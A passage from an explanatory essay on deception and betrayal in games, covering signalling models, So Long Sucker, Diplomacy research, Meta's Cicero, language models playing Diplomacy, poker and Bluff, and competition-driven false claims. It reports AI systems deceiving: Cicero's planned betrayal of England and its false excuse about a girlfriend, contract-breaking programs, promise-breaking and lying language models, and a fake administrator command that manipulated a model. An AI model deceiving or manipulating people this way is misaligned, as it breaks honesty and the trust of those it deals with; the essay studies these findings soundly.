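| Tell the truth, then lie | −10 | +100 | +90 |

Suppose the receiver initially believes there is a 0.6 probability that the sender is a friend. With stakes of 10 and 100, enemies and friends both tell the truth in the first round, so the probability is still 0.6 when the second round begins. She follows his advice again because a friend is more likely than an enemy. If the second stake were 15, enemies would lie in the first round, and a true first report would prove that he was a friend. Even with the same first report and the same stake on it, the report's value as evidence depends on what an enemy could gain later by telling the truth now.

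A record of honesty at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of how someone will act at high stakes. With stakes of 10 and 100, the receiver averages 10 + (0.6 − 0.4) × 100 = 30 points. If enemies always lied in the first round, she would lose that round more often but average 62 points, because she would know whom to trust in the 100-point round.

A suspicious receiver learns a little more. Suppose she starts with a 0.4 probability that the sender is a friend. If every enemy told the truth in the first round, she would still think the sender was probably an enemy in the second and would not follow his advice, so enemies would gain nothing by waiting to lie. In equilibrium, a third of enemies lie in the first round. A true report therefore raises the probability of a friend to 0.5, and she follows the sender's second piece of advice 60% of the time. An enemy who waits then earns an average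 of 10 points, the same as one who lies at once.

A receiver who can set the stakes herself can do better by raising them gradually. An enemy who waits until a later round to lie must first help her win all the earlier stakes. If the stakes are 10, 20, 40 and 80, an enemy who lies in the fourth round loses 70 in the first three and then gains 80, so he ends up with 10, the same as if he had lied in the first. If each stake is slightly less than double the one before, he strictly prefers to lie in the first round. She can then reach a stake of nearly 80 in three steps while risking only 10 to find out whether he is an enemy. This works only if she can check his advice after each round and no round suddenly matters far more than the others.

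In war, the enemy often knows better than the receiver when a lie could do serious damage. After German counter-intelligence gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, it kept the network's radios transmitting to Moscow. At first it sent some accurate and important reports, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network when a false report could do such damage.

The receiver in the two-round example knows that enemies wait before deceiving her, and she takes the risk because the odds favour her. The receivers who fell for the same tactic in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment were mostly less careful, and they did not become more cautious when the stakes rose.

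A promise about an action differs from a report of a fact because the speaker can choose what to promise. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a patient player who meets a series of opponents and announces before each encounter what he intends to do. He can build a reputation for keeping his word instead of one for always doing the same thing. This helps when his circumstances change, because he can promise less when conditions are bad and still be honest.

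### Why a third player makes betrayal more tempting

With two players, a betrayer can gain only what he takes from his partner. A third player can also offer him a reward. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must divide 90 chips, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Alice and Bob agree to take 45 each. Carol, who would get nothing, offers Bob 60 to join her instead. Alice can then offer Carol 45, which is more than the 30 she would get in her deal with Bob.

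This can go on for ever, because a better offer can break any agreement. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' combined shares always add up to 180. At least one pair must therefore have 60 chips or fewer between them, and those two can both do better by splitting all 90 between themselves. Since the game ends when the players divide the chips, there are no later rounds in which a betrayal could count against them.

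Four mathematicians and economists built a parlour game around this problem. De Carufel and Jerade date it to 1950, and Hausner, Nash and colleagues published the rules in *So Long Sucker* (1964). Each of four players starts with seven chips of one colour. A player moves by placing a chip on the table or on top of a pile. If it lands on a chip of the same colour, the owner of that colour captures the pile, removes one of its chips from the game, keeps the rest and moves next. Otherwise the mover chooses the next player from those whose colour is not in the pile. If every colour is in it, the player whose latest chip lies deepest moves next. A player who has to move without a chip is out unless another player donates a captured one, and the last player left wins.

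The players keep all their chips in view, so they can hide only their intentions. They may make any agreement they like, and the rules don't penalize breaking one. Hausner and colleagues explain that a player needs a series of such agreements to win, but that these are usually not enough, and the player may at some point benefit from breaking one.

*So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) shows with an example why the agreements are necessary. Yellow has the move and is running out of chips. Red wants to capture a pile but can do so only if Yellow gives Red the next turn. Red suggests that Yellow play a blue chip on an empty space and pass the move to Red, and promises in return to hand over the yellow chip in the captured pile.

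Yellow has to act first, so Red already has the pile when deciding whether to hand over the chip. In the example, Red hands it over. Red's only reasons to do so are that Yellow may be useful again and that the other players, who heard the promise, will soon be deciding whether to deal with Red themselves. Both reasons weaken as players drop out.

When two players are left, neither has anything to gain by helping the other. De Carufel and Jerade analyse this stage as a game of pure calculation and identify positions in which one side can force a win. Two allies about to eliminate the third player should therefore look ahead to the position that will follow. If one of them sees that he would lose, he has to change sides while the third player is still in the game. His partner can make the same calculation, and so has a reason to strike even earlier. But unlike the traders in a ten-round prisoner's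 dilemma, the players can't simply refuse to cooperate from the start, because a player without allies is an easy target.

The scoring also affects when to betray. Under the original rules only the winner gets anything, so any chance of winning is better than a certain second place. De Carufel and Jerade describe a version in which players score 1, 2, 3 or 4 points in the order they leave the game. Suppose a player is sure of second place if he stays loyal, but will come first if a betrayal succeeds and third if it fails. Loyalty gives him 3 points and betrayal gives him 4 or 2, so betrayal raises his expected score only if it is more likely than not to succeed.

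The rules forbid agreements made before the game starts, and in the version that De Carufel and Jerade study, a deal can't extend beyond the current game, so a player can't promise a favour in a later game in return for loyalty in this one. Players still remember earlier games, though, and De Carufel and Jerade note that a trustworthy reputation matters more when the same people play together repeatedly.

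*Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (Sharan and Adak, 2024) proposes the game as a test for learning programs, because most existing tests involve either pure cooperation or pure competition. Players may not leave the table to talk, so everyone hears every promise. This removes a common opportunity for betrayal, because a player cannot secretly promise the same help to two rivals, as players can in Diplomacy.

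## Lying in the board game Diplomacy: human and computer players

Diplomacy players bargain in private, unlike players of So Long Sucker, and nothing binds them to their promises. Online games leave a full record of what players said and what they did next. Researchers have used these records to study how people betray each other and, more recently, to test whether computer programs' moves match their promises.

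### Why every player needs help

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres. A power can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it owns, and a player who captures 18 of them, a majority, wins outright. Play begins in 1901. In the spring and autumn of each year, the players negotiate and then reveal their orders.

Combat involves no dice. The larger force wins and the defender wins ties, so one army attacking another without help fails. Instead of moving, a unit can support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. For example, an English army in Belgium cannot take the Ruhr from a German army on its own, but if a French army in Burgundy supports it, the attackers outnumber the defender two to one and Germany loses the Ruhr. A player often has too few units to provide this support himself, so he has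 to ask another player for it.

To keep the promise, France has to give up the use of her Burgundy army for that turn. She can break it simply by writing a different order, and England won't know until his own army has attacked. An alliance also frees both partners from guarding their common border, which makes the unguarded provinces there the easiest ones for either partner to capture.

Allies can agree to share a victory, but most players prefer to win alone, so each ally has a reason to betray the other eventually.

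### What people write before they attack a friend

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They used players' orders to identify friends and enemies. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons, and a betrayal was a friendship that ended with at least two hostile acts. They matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never broke. They then compared the messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still helping.

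In one exchange, Germany proposed a joint campaign and offered his support. Austria called the plan perfect, thanked him as a brother, and then invaded Germany.

Other betrayers behaved similarly. They wrote more positive sentences than players in lasting friendships and were slightly more polite than their victims. They talked less about the future than the victims, who used more words such as "next" and "thereafter". As the attack approached, the betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while the victims became more polite and made more requests.

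These signs are faint. Using one season's messages, a statistical model could correctly classify a friendship as lasting or ending in betrayal 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Niculae and colleagues point out that the model did better than the victims, but the comparison is unfair to the victims because the data include only those who didn't see the attack coming. A player who did would have stopped helping or struck first.

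Signs of a coming betrayal should be faint. If betrayers reliably gave themselves away, their victims would learn to recognise the signs and betrayers would learn to avoid them. Niculae and colleagues similarly say that if players could reliably avoid betrayal, there would be hardly any betrayals to detect.

Longer friendships were also less likely to end. The probability that a friendship would end was 35% after two seasons and 23% after ten or more. This could be because trust grows with time, or because the pairs who had least to gain from fighting each other stayed friends longest.

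### Lies that the players marked themselves

A player's orders show that he broke a promise, but not whether he meant to keep it when he made it. To find out, Peskov and co-authors in 2020 had each player mark during the game whether the messages he sent were true and whether he believed the ones he received. Players could report a lie before anyone knew how the turn would end.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used this method in 24 games between people and Cicero, a Diplomacy program built by Meta. Their definition of a lie was a little broader and included hedging about an alliance. The human players sent each other 2,276 messages and marked 45 of them, or 2%, as lies. The receivers suspected 162 messages, including only five of the 45 marked as lies. If they had picked 162 messages at random, they would have found about three.

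Each turn lasted ten minutes, and slower games might give people more time to catch lies. According to *Should I Trust You?* (2025), skilled players learn to notice when an offer is too good to be true, while typical players struggle to. Counting only marked lies also misses some deception, as Wongkamjan and colleagues mention top players who deliberately deceive others without ever saying anything false.

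Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, labelled eight tactics in a large collection of human games. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The strongest correlation was for discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Li and colleagues suggest that detailed plans are convincing because they are hard to fake. Another possible reason is that an ally can check a specific promise against the orders a few minutes later, which is hard to do with a vague one. Lying was not among the eight tactics, so the study doesn't show whether liars did better.

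### Programs that keep, break and punish agreements

Human players differ in many ways besides honesty, so it is hard to measure how breaking promises affects their results. With computer players, researchers can change one habit and keep everything else the same. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with a program that could play Diplomacy but not negotiate. It had learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its play to earn more reward. One of its networks suggested moves, and another estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers left both networks unchanged and added the ability to make agreements.

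Each agreement, or contract, restricts what two players may do in the next turn. In one version, the only possible contract is peace, which means neither side may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. In the other version, a contract lists the exact move of every unit on both sides. Each program can propose one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it has made or received. A contract takes effect only if both sides choose it.

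The programs compare contracts by simulating the next turn under each one. They look for the contract with the highest Nash bargaining score, which is the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. Suppose each player would have a 10% chance of winning without a contract. A contract that raised their chances to 18% and 11% would score 8 × 1 = 8, and one that raised them to 14% and 13% would score 4 × 3 = 12. The programs would choose the second, which divides the benefit more evenly.

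At first the contracts were binding. Programs that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that could not negotiate, and those that could agree only on peace won up to 56% more often.

Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break their contracts. A "simple deviator" accepts contracts and then chooses its moves as if it had accepted none. A "conditional deviator" assumes its partner will keep the contract, simulates the next turn for many of its possible moves, and picks the one that benefits it most. Conditional deviators won two or three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

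The honest programs can defend themselves in two ways. One is to stop negotiating with anyone who breaks a contract, for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups eliminated it. The other is to sanction the deviator by choosing the moves that maximise

(own chance of winning) − (deviator's chance of winning).

For example, a sanctioner would choose a move that gives it a 17% chance of winning and the deviator 15% over one that gives it 20% and the deviator 30%. When sanctioners outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioner.

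These deviators broke contracts whenever they saw the slightest profit, so other players could easily identify and punish them. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. From then on it behaves like a conditional deviator. They set the thresholds for gain and weakness so that it would win as often as possible against six sanctioners. The table shows how it behaved with the best settings.

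| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn in which it broke its word | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioner, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The 53% win rate may overstate the reward for betrayal. An average player in a seven-player game wins about 14% of the time, but this program betrays others only when it is already in a strong position, so it might have won many of those games anyway. The last row is a better guide, and it shows that sanctions left very little to gain from breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues note that some human players also keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

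The weakness of this system is that punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher. Alice lost nothing by punishing Bob in their repeated trades, but the sanctioner in the example above lowers its own chance of winning by three percentage points. It would do better to let others punish the deviator. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioners is close to an equilibrium but not quite in one, so programs that kept learning might gradually stop punishing or start to deviate themselves. The researchers suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

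A conditional deviator accepts a contract without planning to break it and decides only later whether to keep it. It is therefore unreliable rather than insincere. Meta has defended Cicero with a similar distinction.

### Was Cicero honest?

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an AI player that negotiates in ordinary English. It combines a planning program with a language model, an AI system trained to produce text. Noam Brown, one of its creators, had earlier built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

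Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reproduces Meta's explanation of how Cicero plans. Cicero first uses the conversations so far to predict what every player will do this turn, and what the others expect Cicero to do. Then an algorithm called piKL repeatedly looks for more profitable moves, given what the other players are likely to do, while keeping the new predictions close to the original ones. DeepNash and Ataraxos used similar penalties for straying from a reference strategy, but Cicero's reference comes from the conversation, which helps it plan for the people it is playing against.

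The language model then writes messages that fit the planned moves, such as sending a fleet to Portugal and an army to Marseilles when Cicero plays France. Meta says the plans behind Cicero's conversations are often good for both sides.

According to *AI Deception*, Meta's team trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of human messages and taught it to send messages that matched what it expected to do. The team described the result as "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally, but that it sometimes changed its mind. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Meta's MetaAI_Official account said that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed but "does not intentionally lie".

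*AI Deception* disputes this, using transcripts of Cicero's games. In the most serious case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea at England's expense. It then promised England help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. A change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero discussed the attack before it made the promise.

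Two of the other examples are betrayals, but they are consistent with Meta's account because Cicero may have planned to keep each agreement when it made it. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and later broke it. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. In the last example, Cicero made a false statement about itself. A fault had taken it offline for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

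That answer was false from the start, and it shows a gap in Meta's method. Matching messages to planned moves can't prevent false statements about anything else. The same gap may explain the promise to England. "I will help you if someone invades" describes what Cicero would do in a situation that might not arise, so it doesn't necessarily contradict any move planned for the coming turn. A program can therefore be truthful about its next move and still mislead an ally about the alliance.

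Because Cicero stores its plans, it could provide better evidence about lying than a human player. Researchers could compare each promise with the moves Cicero was planning when it wrote the promise. *AI Deception* instead infers the plan against England from what Cicero told Germany. This is strong evidence in that case, but a few chosen transcripts can't show how often Cicero made promises it was not planning to keep.

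### How Cicero compared with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often players broke their commitments. A program translated each message into the moves that the sender was promising to make and compared these with the sender's final orders. The table combines the results with the lies that people marked and suspected. (Cicero did not mark its own messages.)

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the receiver |
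|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | n/a | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | n/a |
| A person to a person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke its commitments about half as often as they did. They also lied to it more than twice as often as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think this was because people believed Cicero didn't hold grudges. Everyone knew a program was playing, and people became quite good at telling which players it controlled.

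These results don't refute *AI Deception*. The detector looks for specific moves and checks each message only against the one before. It can't recognise a player who proposes an alliance with no intention of honouring it, and it would probably miss much of the deception over the North Sea. It also counts every change of plan as a broken commitment, so it can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind. In a test, only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. If it makes more mistakes with human English than with Cicero's, part of the measured difference between humans and Cicero could be error. The safest reading is that Cicero was fairly reliable about individual moves but sometimes deceived people about larger plans.

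Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 by chance, because it filled 99 of the 168 seats. It also ended with more supply centres than people did when they played the same power. As Austria it averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, but as Italy the averages were close, at 4.1 and 3.9.

*AI Deception* says repeated deception helped Cicero win decisively in the game in which it tricked England. Wongkamjan and colleagues found little evidence that messages of any kind were important to Cicero's success. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three wrote normal English, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best condition gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing as France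 rather than Russia gained a player 2.8. These games do not show how much messages help against people, who may respond to them differently.

Cicero was less persuasive than the people it played with, so its advantage seems to come from its tactics. Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they intended to make, which let Wongkamjan and colleagues see when a suggestion changed someone's orders. People's suggestions to each other succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 11% for Cicero's suggestions to people.

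### Language models that were not built for Diplomacy

Cicero's creators trained it on human Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets an ordinary language model play without extra training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for each player. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. The games ended no later than the game year 1925 and had three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves.

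Duffy and colleagues also counted the promises that four models broke, in eight games each. One copy of the language model GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another judged whether France's next orders fulfilled them. The table gives the share of its promises that each model broke. Duffy and colleagues report the overall figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2. The other two figures are averages of the rates for the four kinds of promise, weighted by how often the model made each kind.

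| Model | All promises | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 44% | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 46% | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 51% | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

These rates are far higher than those for Cicero and for people, but the two sets of figures have different denominators. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided broken commitments by the number of messages, most of which contain no promise, while Duffy and colleagues divided them by the number of promises.

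Duffy and colleagues call these "betrayal rates" and suggest that the models break the promises that would most restrict them. This is possible, since giving support ties down a unit, but support is also the hardest order to write correctly. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and Duffy and colleagues report that support orders were often invalid. The judge counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so an invalid attempt to keep a promise could be counted as a betrayal. The judge was also not fully consistent, as its different runs agreed 84% of the time in a check on 50 messages.

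Promises not to attack are better evidence, because a player doesn't need to write a complicated order to leave a neighbour alone. The models differed most on these promises. Kimi-K2 broke about half of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash about a fifth. We still can't tell whether Kimi-K2 was lying when it made them, because the count compares only messages and orders. The private diaries might show what a model was planning at the time.

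Models that broke more promises did not clearly score higher. Duffy and colleagues scored each game by how long France survived and how many supply centres it held, with a bonus for an early victory. Kimi-K2 broke many more promises than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their average scores were 40.6 and 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke almost as many promises as Kimi-K2 and scored only 31.1. These results cover only four models, which is too few to establish a pattern.

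OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 41.2, and has the worst reputation for deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that the company Every ran its own Diplomacy matches between language models, and that the organisers called o3 a "Master of Deception". That was their impression, not a measurement, and o3 was not among the four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues checked. In Duffy and colleagues' games, o3's opponents remained unusually friendly towards it even as its army grew. When the researchers banned all communication, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 increased from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suspect that o3's good relations had made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would not fit its reputation.

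Another experiment tested whether lies work on a language model. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey how to win the others over in a single round of negotiation. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved very little. Sincere apologies and lies did better, with lies succeeding 11% of the time. The most effective method was a fake administrator's command to obey, which succeeded 31% of the time. The results show that Mistral-Small was sometimes credulous, even when the sender had an obvious reason to deceive it. They don't show that models choose to lie, because the model playing Turkey was following instructions.

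## Language models in games of bluffing and competition

Cepheus and Libratus learned poker by playing against themselves, which pushed their bluffing towards a frequency that no opponent can exploit, but they can't explain their bets. Language models learn mostly from human writing, including poker advice, so they can give a reason for every bet and may even state the formula for how often to bluff. This training doesn't make them bluff at that rate, however, and the reason a model gives may not be what produced the bet.

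### Playing against solvers

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with four game-playing programs in limit Texas hold'em and Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game. One of the programs in Leduc was CFR+, the method behind Cepheus. DeepCFR, a version that uses a neural network, replaced it in Texas hold'em. Each pair played 50 deals and then replayed them with the seats swapped. The table shows the net chips that several models won or lost over the 100 games. Its last two rows are for one of the models after further training.

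| Model | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −114 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −25 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on solver play | −34 | −70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, consulting a solver | −3 | −5 |

Despite the paper's title, no professional took part in the games. All eight models lost to the solvers. A player can win or lose up to 14 chips in a single game of Leduc, so a loss of 8 over 100 games could be bad luck, but the losses at limit hold'em are too large to be luck. Some of the models did better against the three other programs, which are not designed to find an equilibrium directly. GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from one of them at Leduc.

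Dai and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. GPT-4o described a king and a ten of different suits as weak and favored folding, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three but then raised, which would look like a bluff to an opponent. Such mismatches were less common than factual mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 2, another language model gave Qwen2.5-3B 1.53 for acting on its reasoning at Leduc, but only 0.18 for factual accuracy.

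Dai and colleagues first tried to correct these faults by training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B about 5,000 examples of a solver's moves with written explanations, then rewarded it for choosing actions that the solver's regrets favoured. The training halved the model's losses to CFR+ at Leduc and made its explanations sound far more professional, but barely improved their factual accuracy.

Their second remedy, ToolPoker, lets the model consult a solver during play. The model sends the solver a description of the situation, receives a recommended action and the relevant odds, and then writes its explanation and acts. This almost eliminated the losses, and Dai and colleagues attribute the rest to occasional errors in calling the solver. But the model relies on the solver's recommendations and hasn't learned for itself how often to bluff.

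### Breaking even without mixing

All eight of those models date from 2024 or 2025. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its program generates new two-player betting games, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a game before. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was well within the margin of error.

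Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated the equilibrium for 27 of the games and had ten models play against it. The five strongest nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra chose an action that was at least as good as any alternative against the equilibrium strategy.

This is an advance on the earlier results, but it reveals little about how often the models bluff. In the game with one hidden card, every bluffing frequency earns the same against an equilibrium opponent, so results against that opponent can show that a player folds winning hands but not that it bluffs at the wrong rate.

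Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models typically don't randomise as equilibrium play requires. The strongest models almost always choose the same action when given the same situation. An observant opponent could exploit this in the game with one hidden card. This predictability matters less in games with many possible hands, such as the nine-card version of von Neumann's game, because the random deal can make a player's actions unpredictable even if the player always plays each hand the same way.

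The measured weakness was small. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an ideal opponent would gain about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting the strongest models' habits and 0.13 by exploiting the weakest models'. They assume that a model otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, so the full weakness could be larger. No opponent in the tournament could have noticed a habit, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

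Some models were much better at exploiting an opponent when they knew its strategy. In another test, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against simple programs, sometimes with a description of how the program would play. They scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1 with the description, but only 0.81 and 0.71 without it. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way, so knowing an opponent's strategy helps only if the model can work out how to respond to it.

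### How Poker Arena scores a bluff

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) put seven models at the same no-limit hold'em table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in play money and came first in 14 tournaments. Grok 4 won $3,705, and Kimi K2 lost the most, $12,558. The other four were too close together to rank.

Singla and colleagues also gave each model a score for bluffing. They count as a bluff any bet or raise after the first three shared cards when the bettor's estimated chance of winning is below 35%. The score is

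0.40S + 0.25I + 0.20T + 0.15 × C/(2F).

- S is the share of bluffs that made every opponent fold.
- I is the share in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew its hand was weak, according to a language model acting as judge.
- T is the share made when the shared cards were favourable for bluffing.
- C is the share of the model's calls that it made with a hand below the same 35% threshold.
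- F is the share of its bets and raises that were bluffs.

Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.83, but from only six bluffs. Four worked, the judge considered all six intentional, and five came with favourable shared cards. Singla and colleagues treat a score as reliable only if it is based on at least 20 bluffs.

The larger problem is that a model could raise its score without bluffing better, by making enormous bets or by finding timid opponents. In equilibrium, the caller determines how often a bluff works, and she folds more often to larger bets. She folds half the time to a bet the size of the pot and ten times in eleven to a bet ten times as large. A player whose bluffs nearly always work at ordinary bet sizes is probably bluffing too little. The score also omits the main benefit of bluffing, which is that opponents call the player's strong hands more often.

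Singla and colleagues say that a score above 0.70 indicates bluffing at appropriate frequencies, but their formula contains no target frequency. F appears only in the last term, and lowering it raises the score. Bluffs made up 5.5% of Grok's bets and raises. If everything else had stayed the same but bluffs had made up a third, as they should in the two-player game with pot-sized bets, Grok's score would have fallen to 0.71. That game is too simple to set a target for seven players, but a sensible measure would at least penalise both too many bluffs and too few.

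The term for favourable cards hardly distinguishes good bluffs from bad ones. The shared cards count as favourable if they include an ace, king or queen, a pair, or three cards of one suit, or if none is higher than a nine. About 83% of possible first three cards qualify, so Grok's five out of six is what we would expect if it had ignored the cards.

The judge's question also covers less than it seems to, because a model can know that its hand is weak without betting in order to make someone fold. Dai and colleagues' example of the ten and the three shows that a model's reasoning may not explain its action. A solver that bluffs perfectly but writes nothing would get no credit for intention. The judge may also be biased. Singla and colleagues say that it comes from a different model family than the players, but they name it as GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the players.

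One of their examples shows how hard it is to define a bluff by the strength of the hand. Grok held an ace and an eight, and the shared cards were a two, a ten, a three and another two. It described its hand as having missed completely and, meaning to bluff, bet $105 into a pot of $155. DeepSeek V3.1 folded a king and a jack. But Grok had the better hand, and DeepSeek could have overtaken it only with a king or a jack on the last card, about a 14% chance.

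### False claims in the card game Bluff

A poker bluff isn't a lie by Sobel's definition, but players of the card game Bluff do lie. They take turns placing cards face down and claiming that all of them are of a required rank, and the first to run out of cards wins. If the opponent challenges a claim and it was false, the liar picks up the pile; otherwise the challenger does. A player may also put down no cards, so nobody has to lie.

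We can roughly estimate how much lying to expect by counting only the cards that change hands in one turn. A correct challenge gives the pile to the liar and a mistaken one gives it to the challenger, so the opponent is indifferent between challenging and passing when half of the claims are false. Suppose the player puts down k cards, bringing the pile to n. A lie gets rid of k cards if it passes, but adds n − k to the player's hand if the opponent challenges. The player is indifferent between lying and putting down nothing when the probability of a challenge is k/n. If the player adds two cards to make a pile of six, the opponent should challenge one time in three.

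Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, had four fairly small open models play a two-player version. All four models write out their reasoning before they act. The prompt explained the rules, including which plays count as lying, and told the model to get rid of all its cards first, but didn't tell it to lie. Merrill and Srivastava then looked for situations in which the same model sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth, and kept one example of each. Because this selection makes half of the examples lies, we can't use them to compare the models' natural rate of lying with the calculation above.

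Merrill and Srivastava measured when a model becomes likely to lie. They cut off its reasoning after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of continuations that ended in a lie. If including one more sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they called it a commitment to deceive. Chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large.

| Model | Lies with a sudden commitment | Average position in the reasoning |
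|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44% | 67% of the way through |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26% | 63% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 39% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 55% |

Sudden commitments to lying usually came in the second half of the reasoning. Most lies had none, possibly because the lie was likely from the start or its probability rose gradually. The method may also have missed some sudden commitments, because it tested only about 15 sentences in each piece of reasoning. In 49% of GPT-OSS-20B's honest plays, a single sentence sharply reduced the chance of a lie.

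### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition can produce false claims when no game rule permits them. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronic products, writing campaign statements for political candidates, and writing social-media posts about news stories. In each task, the model received a real product description, biography or article and wrote two competing messages about it. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the message they preferred.

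El and Zou then trained the model to write messages like the winning one. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience's choice was the only measure of success, so a false claim carried no penalty unless it made the audience less likely to choose the message. According to El and Zou, harmful behaviour increased even though they had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

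GPT-4o compared each message with its source to detect false claims. The table gives the results for the second kind of training. The third column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins (percentage points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
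| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were small. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could be chance. Its false social-media posts rose from about 17 to 49, the 188.6% increase that El and Zou report in their abstract, and that rise is much less likely to be chance.

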